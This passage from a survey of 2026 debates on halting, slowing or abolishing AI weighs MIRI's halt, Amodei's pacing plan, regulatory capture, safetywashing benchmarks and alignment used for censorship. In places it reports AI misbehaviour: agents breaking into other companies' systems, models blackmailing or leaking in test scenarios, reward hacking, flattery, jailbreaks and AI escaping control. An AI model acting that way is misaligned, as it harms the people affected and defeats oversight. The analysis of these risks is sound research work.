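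The bill therefore combines a ban on one class of systems with a temporary halt and a programme of repair. The threshold for the ban is unclear. One part of the definition covers any AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. On a broad reading, this might already include the leading models of 2026, in which case the bill would abolish systems that millions of people use.

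The table compares MIRI's proposed halt and the Act with the abolition of all AI that Dan McQuillan and others propose. MIRI's entry for existing systems comes from the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues.

| | MIRI's halt | The Act | Abolition of all AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground | Future loss of control | Future loss of control, and the present power of "Big Tech oligarchs" | Present harm and concentrated power |
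| Scope | More capable AI, worldwide | Superintelligence and advanced AI development | AI together with the institutions that use it |
| Duration | Until a condition is met | Permanent for superintelligence, temporary for the rest | No planned end |
| What would end the refusal | A solution to alignment | For the temporary pause, a working regulator with clear rules | At most, a different economic order |
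| Existing systems | Keep the safe ones | Monitor them and remove dangerous abilities | Stop using them |

Calling for a halt until alignment is solved assumes that a solution might be possible. MIRI thus shares the reformist hope that people can make AI safe by changing it, but thinks they must solve alignment before they build advanced AI. An abolitionist who objects to the companies' power would still object to a perfectly aligned superintelligence, perhaps more strongly, because it would obey its owner.

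How long such a halt lasts depends on what counts as a solution. If governments demanded the general guarantee of alignment that Großmann considers impossible, they might never lift the halt, which would make it abolition in practice. If they accepted a good safety record on weaker models, they might lift it quickly, but safety would still be untested at the level of capability that worries MIRI. A treaty would need to specify in advance which evidence is enough, and the science needed to decide that does not yet exist.

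OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warned in November 2026 that even a perfectly aligned AI might escape human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If so, solving alignment would not be enough to end a halt safely. Altman and Brockman propose something milder than a halt. They want shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and would let a company cross each limit after proving its safeguards.

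### Proposals to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that eventually gained 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, since no company or country wants to do it alone, but they did not ask anyone to slow down. This makes the letter one of the milder positions, although some signatories went further in their personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate "to slow down the race" in order to survive.

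Amodei wants an actual slowdown, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Amodei and MIRI therefore agree that nobody should build a system that cannot be made safe, but they disagree about whether companies can make AI safe while they continue to develop it.

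His plan for legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block the training or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. It has also delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up the model).

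The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled how much time these measures would gain. The table's estimates come from Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. They are medians with wide uncertainty and assume the waits continue while AI takes over more of the research.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Delaying one model's pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive |
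| Waiting 14 days with each new model | About 2 weeks before AI fully automates AI research, and 4 weeks before it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting 60–90 days with each new model | About 2 months before full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months before nearly all white-collar work |

The six-week delay postpones the danger by only about 5 to 7 per cent of its length because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period gains more time because it applies again to every new model. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", but he is comparing it with the lead of one American company over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A delay can therefore set Anthropic back against its competitors and still do little to postpone the danger.

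People who favour a halt found the plan much too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but revised the figure to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. The comparison depends on there being an edge nearby that a slower driver would not see in time. Amodei would say that testing lets developers see some way ahead.

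Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts the strategy behind the plan. Amodei hopes that a leading company with good safety practices will push its rivals to copy them. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens, but says the company also pushes its rivals to build superintelligence faster. This is an entrenchment argument against alignment work at such a company, because safety becomes a reason to stay in the lead. Its strength depends on how much the company speeds up its rivals, which nobody has measured.

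Lifland recommends pausing AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. Unlike MIRI's halt, which would end only once AI could be developed safely, his could also end because negotiations failed.

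### If competitors continue

The most common objection to a halt is that others will carry on. A company that stops alone loses its place to a less careful rival, and a country that stops alone may lose its place to an authoritarian one. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. If both are right, the United States would use up its lead long before the safety work was done, so it would need an agreement with China.

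MIRI accepts the objection, so its researchers drafted a treaty instead of asking companies to stop one by one. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had also paused, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. Amodei said in February 2026 that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down on similar terms.

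What it would take to make a company halt depends on whether it would prefer to halt if the others did. Suppose a company values a halt by everyone at 10, racing while the others halt at 8, racing along with everyone else at 4, and halting alone at 0. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to the others halting. Halting is worth 10*q* to the company, and racing is worth 8*q* + 4(1−*q*). Halting is better when *q* is more than two-thirds, so inspections that build trust could be enough. But if the company values racing while the others halt at 12, racing is always better, however sure it is that they will halt, and only a penalty would change its choice.

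The record so far suggests that trust is not enough. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026, but VandeHei and Allen observed two months later that there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. VandeHei and Allen also report that some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic want their companies to stop training new models entirely, so the companies' official positions do not reflect some internal disagreement.

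### Regulatory capture and liability

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", the use of regulation by an industry's leaders to protect themselves from competition. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, while the many businesses that make small custom models cannot. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks would rely on product liability instead of an approval system. In *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), he told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

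Sacks is right that fixed costs favour large firms, but legislators could exempt small ones by applying the rules only to models above a certain level of capability. Safety advocates would worry about where to draw that line, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards. Amodei wants to keep liability and add regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees. Liability gives a company reason to prevent harms it could afford to pay for, but it does much less to deter a disaster that would bankrupt the company or leave nobody to sue it.

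The charge applies differently to a halt. A waiting period before using a new model most disadvantages whoever has the best model, but a full halt could still protect the leaders. If it banned large training runs but let everyone keep existing systems, the owners of today's best models would face no new challengers. The draft treaty would similarly let them keep safe systems. If a halt allowed anyone to train up to today's level, rivals could catch up, but more companies would have models close to the dangerous range. Abolitionists who fear entrenchment have reason to look closely at this choice, which supporters of a halt tend to treat as a technical detail.

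Distrust of the companies can also lead to a demand for more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he does not want the industry to police itself because, he notes, Anthropic is winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. He wants the government to make the decision instead of Amodei. Sacks shares his doubts about the motives behind Amodei's plan, but wants the government to do less than Amodei proposes.

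### Resilience instead of a halt

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) dispute the premise, which they say many enthusiasts and many opponents of AI share, that better AI will transform society almost by itself. They say this premise leads the opponents to concentrate on slowing AI down. They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how fast AI affects the world. Even if AI discovers drugs faster, for example, clinical trials still take years.

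They accept that slowing AI can buy valuable time, but they object to relying on it. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they think society needs defences that work even when somebody has a dangerous one. They call resilience the most neglected of these defences. It could include repairing software flaws faster or keeping hospitals working through a cyberattack. They also want institutions to reform themselves, and criticise people who try to keep existing professions and procedures as they are.

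Evidence from Kapoor and colleagues bears on MIRI's first premise. They asked AI agents to conduct open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on tasks that are not. If that gap persists, AI will take longer to automate AI research, and governments will have more time. This result about 2026 models may not hold for long, though, and they plan to repeat the test regularly.

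Resilience is a good answer to harms that society can survive and learn from, including most cyberattacks, but a weak one to the extinction MIRI describes, because no one would be left to recover. The central disagreement is therefore whether a very capable AI could overcome the practical obstacles that slow everyone else. MIRI thinks it could, because it would surpass people at strategy as well as science, while Kapoor and colleagues think institutions would continue to constrain it.

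Kapoor and Narayanan also co-wrote *Against Predictive Optimization*, which puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to use a new risk score. Compared with most supporters of a halt, they are more willing to reject a system already in use and less willing to rely on stopping systems that do not exist yet.

### How critics of present harms respond

Fight for the Future, a digital-rights group that campaigns against AI surveillance, takes AI companies' warnings seriously but distrusts the people who give them. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, says unregulated AI threatens human rights and liberty, "if not humanity itself". Greer wants strict regulation that holds companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevents future harm. She also wants lawmakers to listen to independent experts and the communities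 most affected, and to avoid undermining open-source models or entrenching the largest companies.

That last demand could conflict with a halt. Anyone can download an open model and train it further, so a government that wanted to stop all dangerous development would probably have to restrict some open models. Greer's position is more compatible with a halt on only the largest training runs than with one that also controls published models.

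AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decisions, rejects more of the argument. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, say they take long-term risks seriously but reject superintelligence as the sole focus. They have three main objections:

- People who talk about superintelligence often treat its arrival as inevitable. The debate then turns to how to align it, and nobody asks which AI systems people want.
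- Estimates of the risk look precise, but they are opinions about events without precedent. A coin has a measured frequency of heads, while a survey about future AI collects personal judgements.
- When someone multiplies even a 1 per cent risk of extinction by nearly infinite future generations, the result outweighs every present concern, including human rights.

The second objection applies directly to MIRI's 90 per cent estimate. The third applies less well, because if the probability were anywhere near that high, the threat to people now alive would be enough to justify a halt. The first fits companies that call superintelligence inevitable, but not people who want to ban it. Loi and colleagues cite Yudkowsky's 2023 call to shut down AI as a pessimistic example of determinism, but demanding a shutdown would be pointless if nobody could stop AI. They themselves say that superintelligence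 should be treated as an outcome that policy can promote or avoid, and a halt is one way to avoid it.

Loi and colleagues also cite $336 million that the funder Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research, and argue that a focus on distant risks suits technology companies because addressing those risks does not threaten current profits. This argument was easier to make in 2025. A halt, or even a 90-day wait, would cost the leading companies a great deal of money. But the argument still applies to alignment research that lets a company look responsible while it sells the same products.

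*Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (Bender and Muldowney, 2026) rejects the AI on sale now. It argues that recognising AI's harms while leaving room for responsible use is untenable, and it attributes the problem to the systems, the companies behind them and the governments those companies influence. A treaty that preserved today's chatbots would leave these problems in place.

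### Joint campaigns

These groups can still want the same thing for a while. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (March 2026), a call to keep people in charge of AI, has the support of the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and Pause AI, which campaign on the dangers of advanced AI. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders also endorsed it. Sanders likewise shares his opposition to data centres with Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

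Data centres are a useful target for such a coalition because stopping one serves several purposes. Residents save water and electricity, opponents of the industry limit its growth, and supporters of a halt deprive developers of computing power. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a draft bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would stop new construction until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI's dangers. The groups can all support that wording even if they want different laws.

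Supporters of a halt and abolitionists would stop campaigning under different conditions. If researchers solved alignment, MIRI would have no more reason to seek a halt, but opponents of concentrated power would face companies with a more useful product. If the public took over the AI companies and every welfare office stopped using risk scores, many abolitionists would have most of what they want, but MIRI would still see the same danger. The two groups could also disagree about how to enforce a ban they both supported. A prison abolitionist, for example, would have trouble supporting the 20-year sentences in the Sanders and Casar bill.

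## What each position tells a researcher to work on

Two researchers who both call themselves abolitionists may choose opposite projects. A targeted abolitionist wants to end one system or one class of uses, such as face searches by police, while a whole-AI abolitionist wants to end all of them. The table lists what these two, a reformist and a halt advocate would each do with six lines of research, and the premise behind each choice. The entries are inferences, and few people would agree with a whole column, since most combine positions.

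| Line of work | Reformist | Targeted abolitionist | Whole-AI abolitionist | Halt advocate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training from feedback | Fund. Better training reduces harm. | Redirect to making general models refuse the banned use. Otherwise they replace the banned tool. | Stop. It makes a product that concentrates power easier to sell. | Stop for more capable models. A method that works on weak models may fail on strong ones. |
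| Interpretability | Fund. A developer who finds the cause of a fault can remove it. | Redirect to showing what a system bases its decisions on. That evidence can support a ban. | Stop. A system that people understand still serves its owner. | Fund, on existing models. Nobody can safely end a halt without understanding AI. |
| Dangerous-capability evaluation | Fund. The results show which safeguards a model needs. | Fund if a bad result triggers withdrawal. Otherwise a good result only adds legitimacy. | Redirect to public evidence against the industry. A pass helps entrench AI. | Fund. Governments need to know where to set the limit. |
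| Filtering training data | Fund. Removing knowledge lasts longer than suppressing it. | Fund for abilities that nobody should have. It removes a use from every copy. | Redirect to keeping people's work out of training data. The industry depends on taking it. | Fund only as a stopgap. A superintelligence could work out what the filter removed. |
| Verification of a halt | Redirect to checking safety rules. Development can continue if companies obey them. | Redirect to checking bans. Some owners carry on after a ban. | Fund. Limits on computing power shrink the industry. | Fund first. No country will stop unless it can check the others. |
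| Audits led by affected people | Fund. They find harms that developers miss. | Fund if the auditors can end the system. The people it harms should decide. | Redirect to organising. Proof of harm seldom brings change by itself. | Leave to others. Present harms do not show whether superintelligence is safe. |

Research on verification has some use under all four positions, because inspectors who can tell that a data centre is running a large training job could enforce a halt, a ban on one kind of model, or an ordinary safety rule. The positions disagree more about training from feedback, because it both reduces harm and improves the product.

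A halt advocate who funds interpretability assumes that researchers can make progress without increasingly capable models to study. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* (2026), a study posted on the forum LessWrong, tested this assumption on 521 papers and blog posts from 2019 to 2025. A language model scored 477 of them by how far the main result depended on frontier models, the most capable of their time. Only 13 (2.7 per cent) required a frontier model. In another 157, more capable models made the results stronger, but the main result also held in weaker models. The remaining 307 needed only lesser models or none.

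All 43 theory papers and 86.5 per cent of the 104 interpretability papers needed only less capable models or none, but 62.5 per cent of evaluation work benefited from more capable models. A halt would therefore probably slow evaluation more than interpretability.

The 2.7 per cent figure understates how much past progress in AI helped. The share of work that needed only weaker models or none fell from 88 per cent for 2019–2022 to 61 per cent in 2023, probably because researchers had started to study the new chat models. If AI development had halted in 2021, they would not have had those models. We can't tell from the published record what a halt today would keep researchers from finding.

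### Four questions about a data filter

The questions Critical Resistance asks about police reforms can help a researcher judge a planned project, such as a filter that removes text about biological weapons from a model's training data.

| Question, adapted to AI | Answer for the filter |
|---|---|
| Does it reduce the money spent on developing AI? | No. It adds a small cost, and the filtered model may be easier to sell. |
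| Does it challenge the belief that more capable AI makes people safer? | Partly. The developer admits that a model should not learn everything, but can advertise the result as safe. |
| Does it reduce what the system can do? | Yes, if the developer keeps no unfiltered copy. |
| Does it reduce how widely people use the system? | No. The developer may feel free to let anyone download it, since users can't easily restore the missing knowledge. |

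The filter gets a clear yes on one question, a better result than police body cameras got. Whether that is enough depends on how much of AI an abolitionist wants to end. A targeted abolitionist who wants to end only AI's help with biological weapons gets most of what they want from that yes, and can ignore the questions about money and wider use. A whole-AI abolitionist would give those two questions the most weight and probably reject the project.

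None of the four questions is about who chooses what the filter removes. If the filter removed every mention of the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre instead, the answers about money, ability and use would stay the same.

### Alignment methods as tools for censors

Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, argue that alignment methods serve whoever controls them, so a government can use the same techniques to stop a model from explaining how to make bombs or from criticising the government. They match each main method with reported cases.

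| Method | Cost and depth | Reported case |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering data before training | Very expensive, and hard for users to get around | Chinese companies remove text that contains politically "problematic" keywords |
| Training on preferences or written rules | Moderately expensive, and users can sometimes get around it | China's internet regulator reportedly makes developers prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party |
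| Hidden instructions and output filters | Cheap and quick, but shallow | The Chinese model Yi-large replaced an answer critical of Xi Jinping with a refusal after it had already written the answer |

Companies can do this without any government involvement. Ball and Hackemann also cite Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company. Its answers moved towards Musk's political views, apparently because the company had changed Grok's hidden instructions. Some of the changes led Grok to praise Hitler.

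Censorship can also spread to models whose developers never intended it. Western models have answered less openly on some subjects when prompted in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text in that script.

All alignment suppresses some outputs, so Ball and Hackemann need a definition of misuse. They count a use of alignment as misuse if it violates internationally recognised human rights, such as freedom of expression, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision. The human-rights test is reasonably clear, but the second test could cover many ordinary commercial decisions, such as which products a chatbot recommends.

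The cases are good evidence that governments and companies use these methods to control information. They are weaker evidence that alignment researchers made censorship more effective, because keyword filters are much older than alignment research and a government can also ban a foreign model, as China does. Alignment research probably helps censors most when it lets them keep a useful model and remove only the unwelcome parts.

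Researchers who study jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's safeguards, face a harder choice about which restrictions to work on and whom to help. Ball and Hackemann consider a libertarian argument that jailbreaks are a kind of insurance for freedom, like the VPNs people use to get past internet censorship. A defence that stops every jailbreak would stop a dissident as well as a terrorist, and researchers can't solve this by improving the defence.

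Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop. They recommend tests that can detect political suppression without the developer's help, disclosure of alignment methods to independent auditors, and competition between developers so that users can choose another model. Competition helps little in a country that permits only approved models, but the tests would still work there if people outside it ran them.

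### Alignment as product development

Companies can also use alignment to sell more. In *The Artificiality of Alignment* (The Gradient, 2023), Jessica Dai argues that financial incentives often turn alignment work into "product development in disguise".

Dai's argument starts from training on feedback, which steers a chatbot toward the answers that people, or another model, judge more helpful, harmless and honest. She points out that companies have long used focus groups in a similar way. The method works well for learning what customers like, but their preferences may have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

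The method can also make a chatbot sound good without changing much else about it. Some of the principles Anthropic used for Claude asked which answer "implies" that the system wants only the good of humanity, and a model can satisfy such a principle by wording its answer well. Dai asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M. Both invented a shy, studious girl called Mei whose parents expected too much of her, a stereotype that training to avoid racial slurs had not removed.

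Dai thinks the research problems are worth pursuing and does not ask the companies to stop, but she objects to relying on the people who will gain most from widespread AI to protect everyone else from it. She also argues that AI could cause a catastrophe only if people gave it important decisions and direct access to resources such as the power grid. A researcher who accepts this could study when to refuse AI such access, which would suit a targeted abolitionist better than more chatbot training.

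A customer who dislikes being lied to gives the company a reason to make its model honest, so the overlap between a safe product and a popular one is not in itself a fault. Dai's argument is strongest when users like unsafe behavior, as they did with GPT-4o's flattery. It is weaker for work that wins few customers, such as Anthropic's published account of how its own models broke into other people's systems.

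### What safety benchmarks measure

If much alignment work is really product development, models should do better on alignment tests simply because they are more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether they do. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their method has three steps:

1. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning, and put the tests on a common scale.
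2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these scores that separated the models most. This single number captured 70.8 per cent of the variation, and they called it a model's capabilities score.
3. They ranked the models by this score and again by each safety benchmark, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the order is identical, −1 that it is reversed, and 0 that the rankings are unrelated.

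They oriented every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. The table gives some of their results.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
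| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues compared the capability tests with one another to judge what counts as a high correlation, and found an average of 0.68. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* gives a similar figure, a median of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. MT-Bench is therefore about as closely related to general capability as one capability test is to another. Ren and colleagues found high correlations for around half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

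These results support Dai's charge about training on human preferences, but count against it for work on jailbreaks, flattery and dangerous knowledge. More capable models flattered users more and knew more about weapons, so developers who pursued only capability would have made both problems worse.

A safety benchmark that correlates highly with general capability may still measure something valuable. More capable models may be more truthful, which benefits their users. But then ordinary development will deliver the improvement, and a safety researcher can do more good elsewhere. Ren and colleagues recommend working on problems that persist or get worse as models improve, and they want researchers to report this correlation for every new safety benchmark.

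The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of problem. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and researchers commonly score it in two ways. The Brier score also improves when a model gets more answers right, so it had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy across chat models. The other score measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy, and it had a correlation of 0.20. A company that used the Brier score to compare its new model with its old one could announce better calibration when the model had only become more accurate.

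The correlations can also change. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the researchers' summary of their paper, notes that truthfulness was less closely tied to capability in weaker models, and predicts that avoiding flattery will also become more closely tied to capability. If so, a problem that persists now may go away as models become more capable, and a researcher should recheck the correlation before spending years on it.

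A later study, *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent relationship between capability and safety in AI agents. It compared the results of up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks with their results on two tests of knowledge. Models with more knowledge did better at customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60), but they were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44). Knowledge had almost no relation to resisting jailbreaks (0.08). With about 40 models, the last two correlations became −0.16 and 0.34. These changes are small enough to be chance, so neither the early nor the later figures are a sound basis for a research programme.

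The study also found that models from different developers differed in safety even when they had similar knowledge. This is encouraging for reformists because it suggests that safety depends partly on developers' choices. But the study could not show which choices mattered, and it included only a few models from each developer.

Two of their other findings are reasons to be careful when choosing a model by its safety score. Among seven models, those that were better at resisting harmful tasks seemed worse at recognising harmless behaviour (a correlation of −0.64), but among 18 models the correlation was close to zero (0.02). On one benchmark, a program that answered "unsafe" to everything would have scored 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

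A single overall score is therefore risky. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Rivera, Shah and colleagues analysed eight safety benchmarks across 192 models and found that three separate qualities explained most of the differences: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The Center for AI Safety, where many of the *Safetywashing* researchers worked, now publishes a Risk Index that averages six tests into one number, according to its *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. Such an average makes companies easier to compare, but a model could improve its score by refusing more often while becoming less truthful.

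### Whether safety research brings dangerous AI sooner

AI researcher Andrew Critch makes a broader charge than Dai, arguing that advances in safety and alignment almost always shorten the time until more powerful AI arrives. When researchers find a way to make a model do what people want, companies use it almost at once to release products sooner and build better tools for their own developers. Critch concludes that no technical advance is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who uses it.

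He does not conclude that people should stop this research, or that faster progress is always bad. If computing power piled up while AI stood still, for example, a later discovery might cause a sudden and more dangerous jump. He wants researchers, before publishing an idea, to work out how companies and governments will apply it.

How much a project speeds up alignment relative to dangerous AI matters more than whether it speeds AI up at all. Suppose alignment needs another 20 years of work at the present rate and dangerous AI will arrive in 10, so alignment will be 10 years late. A project that saves a year of alignment work but brings dangerous AI three months closer cuts that delay to nine years and three months. A project that saves only one month of alignment work and brings AI three months closer lengthens the delay by two months. Only the first is worth doing on these grounds.

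One reply to Critch is that there are too few safety researchers to add much to capability work. If ten people work on capability for every one who works on safety, and all are equally productive, then moving every safety researcher to capability would increase capability work by only 10 per cent. What they contribute by accident is presumably smaller. But averages can hide a few very large effects. For example, alignment researchers helped to develop training from human feedback, which then helped turn language models into popular chatbots.

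On this reasoning, theoretical research and work on problems with no commercial value are safer choices than work on making models better at following instructions. Interpretability is harder to classify, because a method for finding faults inside a model could also help a developer make it more capable. Nobody has measured how many months any of these fields has added or saved, so researchers who use Critch's argument to choose a project rely mostly on judgement.

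### Economic growth as the deeper cause

Critch asks researchers to predict how companies will use their work. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) think companies will use it in much the same way for as long as the economy depends on growth. They work in post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should pursue human wellbeing within environmental limits instead of GDP growth. They argue that companies competing for profit and speed have reasons to neglect safety, so aligning AI with human values requires first aligning the economy with those values.

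They would change the industry in several ways:

- Governments would cap the energy or computing power that AI can use. Without a cap, companies tend to respond to a more efficient system by using it more, which cancels some or all of the savings.
- Non-profit bodies, cooperatives or an international laboratory would take over from companies that answer to shareholders.
- Developers would build tools that people use for particular problems, and give these priority over agents that make decisions for them.
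- Designers would replace optimising with "satisficing", which means meeting several minimum needs at once without pushing any single goal to an extreme.

O'Neill and colleagues' proposals combine reform with abolition. They would keep much of the technology and change who owns it, so they object mainly to the industry behind AI. A researcher who agreed with them might build a system that helps scientists understand proteins but cannot act in the world, or study how a cap on computing power would work.

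Their account of incentives is persuasive, but they go too far in claiming that developing advanced AI in a growth economy would train the AI itself to pursue exponential growth. Developers train models to predict text, please raters and complete tasks, none of which is the same as increasing GDP. A cooperative that used the same training methods would face many of the same faults, including reward hacking, because these faults depend on how developers score a model, not who owns it. Satisficing does not remove the problem either, since a model could cheat on the measurement of a minimum need just as it cheats on a coding exercise.

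Timing is another difficulty. O'Neill and colleagues expect human-level AI soon and call society dangerously unprepared, but changing the purpose of an economy would probably take decades. A cap on computing power could come much sooner, and advocates of a halt would support it too.

### If companies will deploy the systems anyway

The usual reply to all these charges is that companies will release AI whatever alignment researchers do, and that unaligned systems would be worse. Ball and Hackemann give this as their reason for continuing alignment research. They point to reports of people driven to suicide by chatbots with missing or faulty safeguards, and to criminals who could more easily use a model without safeguards. They expect the need for alignment research to grow as systems act with less supervision.

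The reply is sound if alignment doesn't affect how much people use AI, but a safer product usually attracts more users, and institutions give it more important work. If alignment reduces the harm from each use by 80 per cent, total harm still falls unless use grows more than fivefold. If it reduces the harm by half, doubling use cancels the benefit. Searches of the British police's face database more than quadrupled after an upgrade, so growth on this scale does happen.

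How well the reply works therefore depends on the system. A chatbot that millions of people already use will still be in use next year, so fixing its answers about suicide will almost certainly do more good than harm. But a city may drop a welfare risk score if nobody can make it work, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check, so a researcher who repairs one may be the reason it goes into use. The reply is also weak for the most advanced models if companies would hold them back until someone had made them safe enough to sell.

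An individual can also argue that somebody else will do the work if they refuse. This is often true of routine engineering jobs, but less true of work that needs a rare specialist. If many specialists refuse together, as American architects eventually agreed to do for execution chambers, they can change what an institution can build.

### Working inside or outside the companies

A researcher who decides to work on alignment still has to choose whom to work for. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* found that 36 per cent of safety papers with known affiliations had at least one author at a leading AI company. Among the most cited papers, the share was 52 per cent. Yet a classifier labelled 94 per cent of the companies' own papers as not dependent on frontier models. Most of this research could in principle be done elsewhere, though citations suggest that people pay more attention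 to it when it comes from a company. Researchers who want to study a new model before its release have fewer alternatives to working at a company.

In autumn 2026 two companies created an option between working inside an AI company and working outside one. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from the evaluator METR access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These four publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays.

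A reformist has good reason to welcome this access, because outside auditors have rarely had it. A targeted abolitionist would ask what happens after a bad report, since evaluators can publish their findings under these arrangements but the company still decides whether to release the model. A whole-AI abolitionist also has grounds for suspicion, based on Mathiesen's rule of thumb that a change officials push for eagerly probably strengthens the system. An evaluator could answer that suspicion by publishing a finding that the company clearly did not want.

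Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI showed how uncertain the limits on such talk can be. The company confirmed on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the cause a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details.

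The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to keep AI systems monitorable, and according to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In their letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

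The public evidence isn't enough to determine who is right. Both accounts could be partly true if the researchers shared something that they considered necessary for safety and OpenAI considered sensitive. The dispute would then be over who decides what an evaluator may learn. A written rule that lists what employees may tell evaluators, and protects those who follow it, would make future cases easier to judge.

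Outside the companies, researchers who study AI's present harms, a field usually called AI ethics, seldom work with those who study AI safety. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that more than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the communities, so much of the contact could be lost if a few people left. Co-authorship doesn't capture informal conversation, but it is a fair sign of who plans research together.

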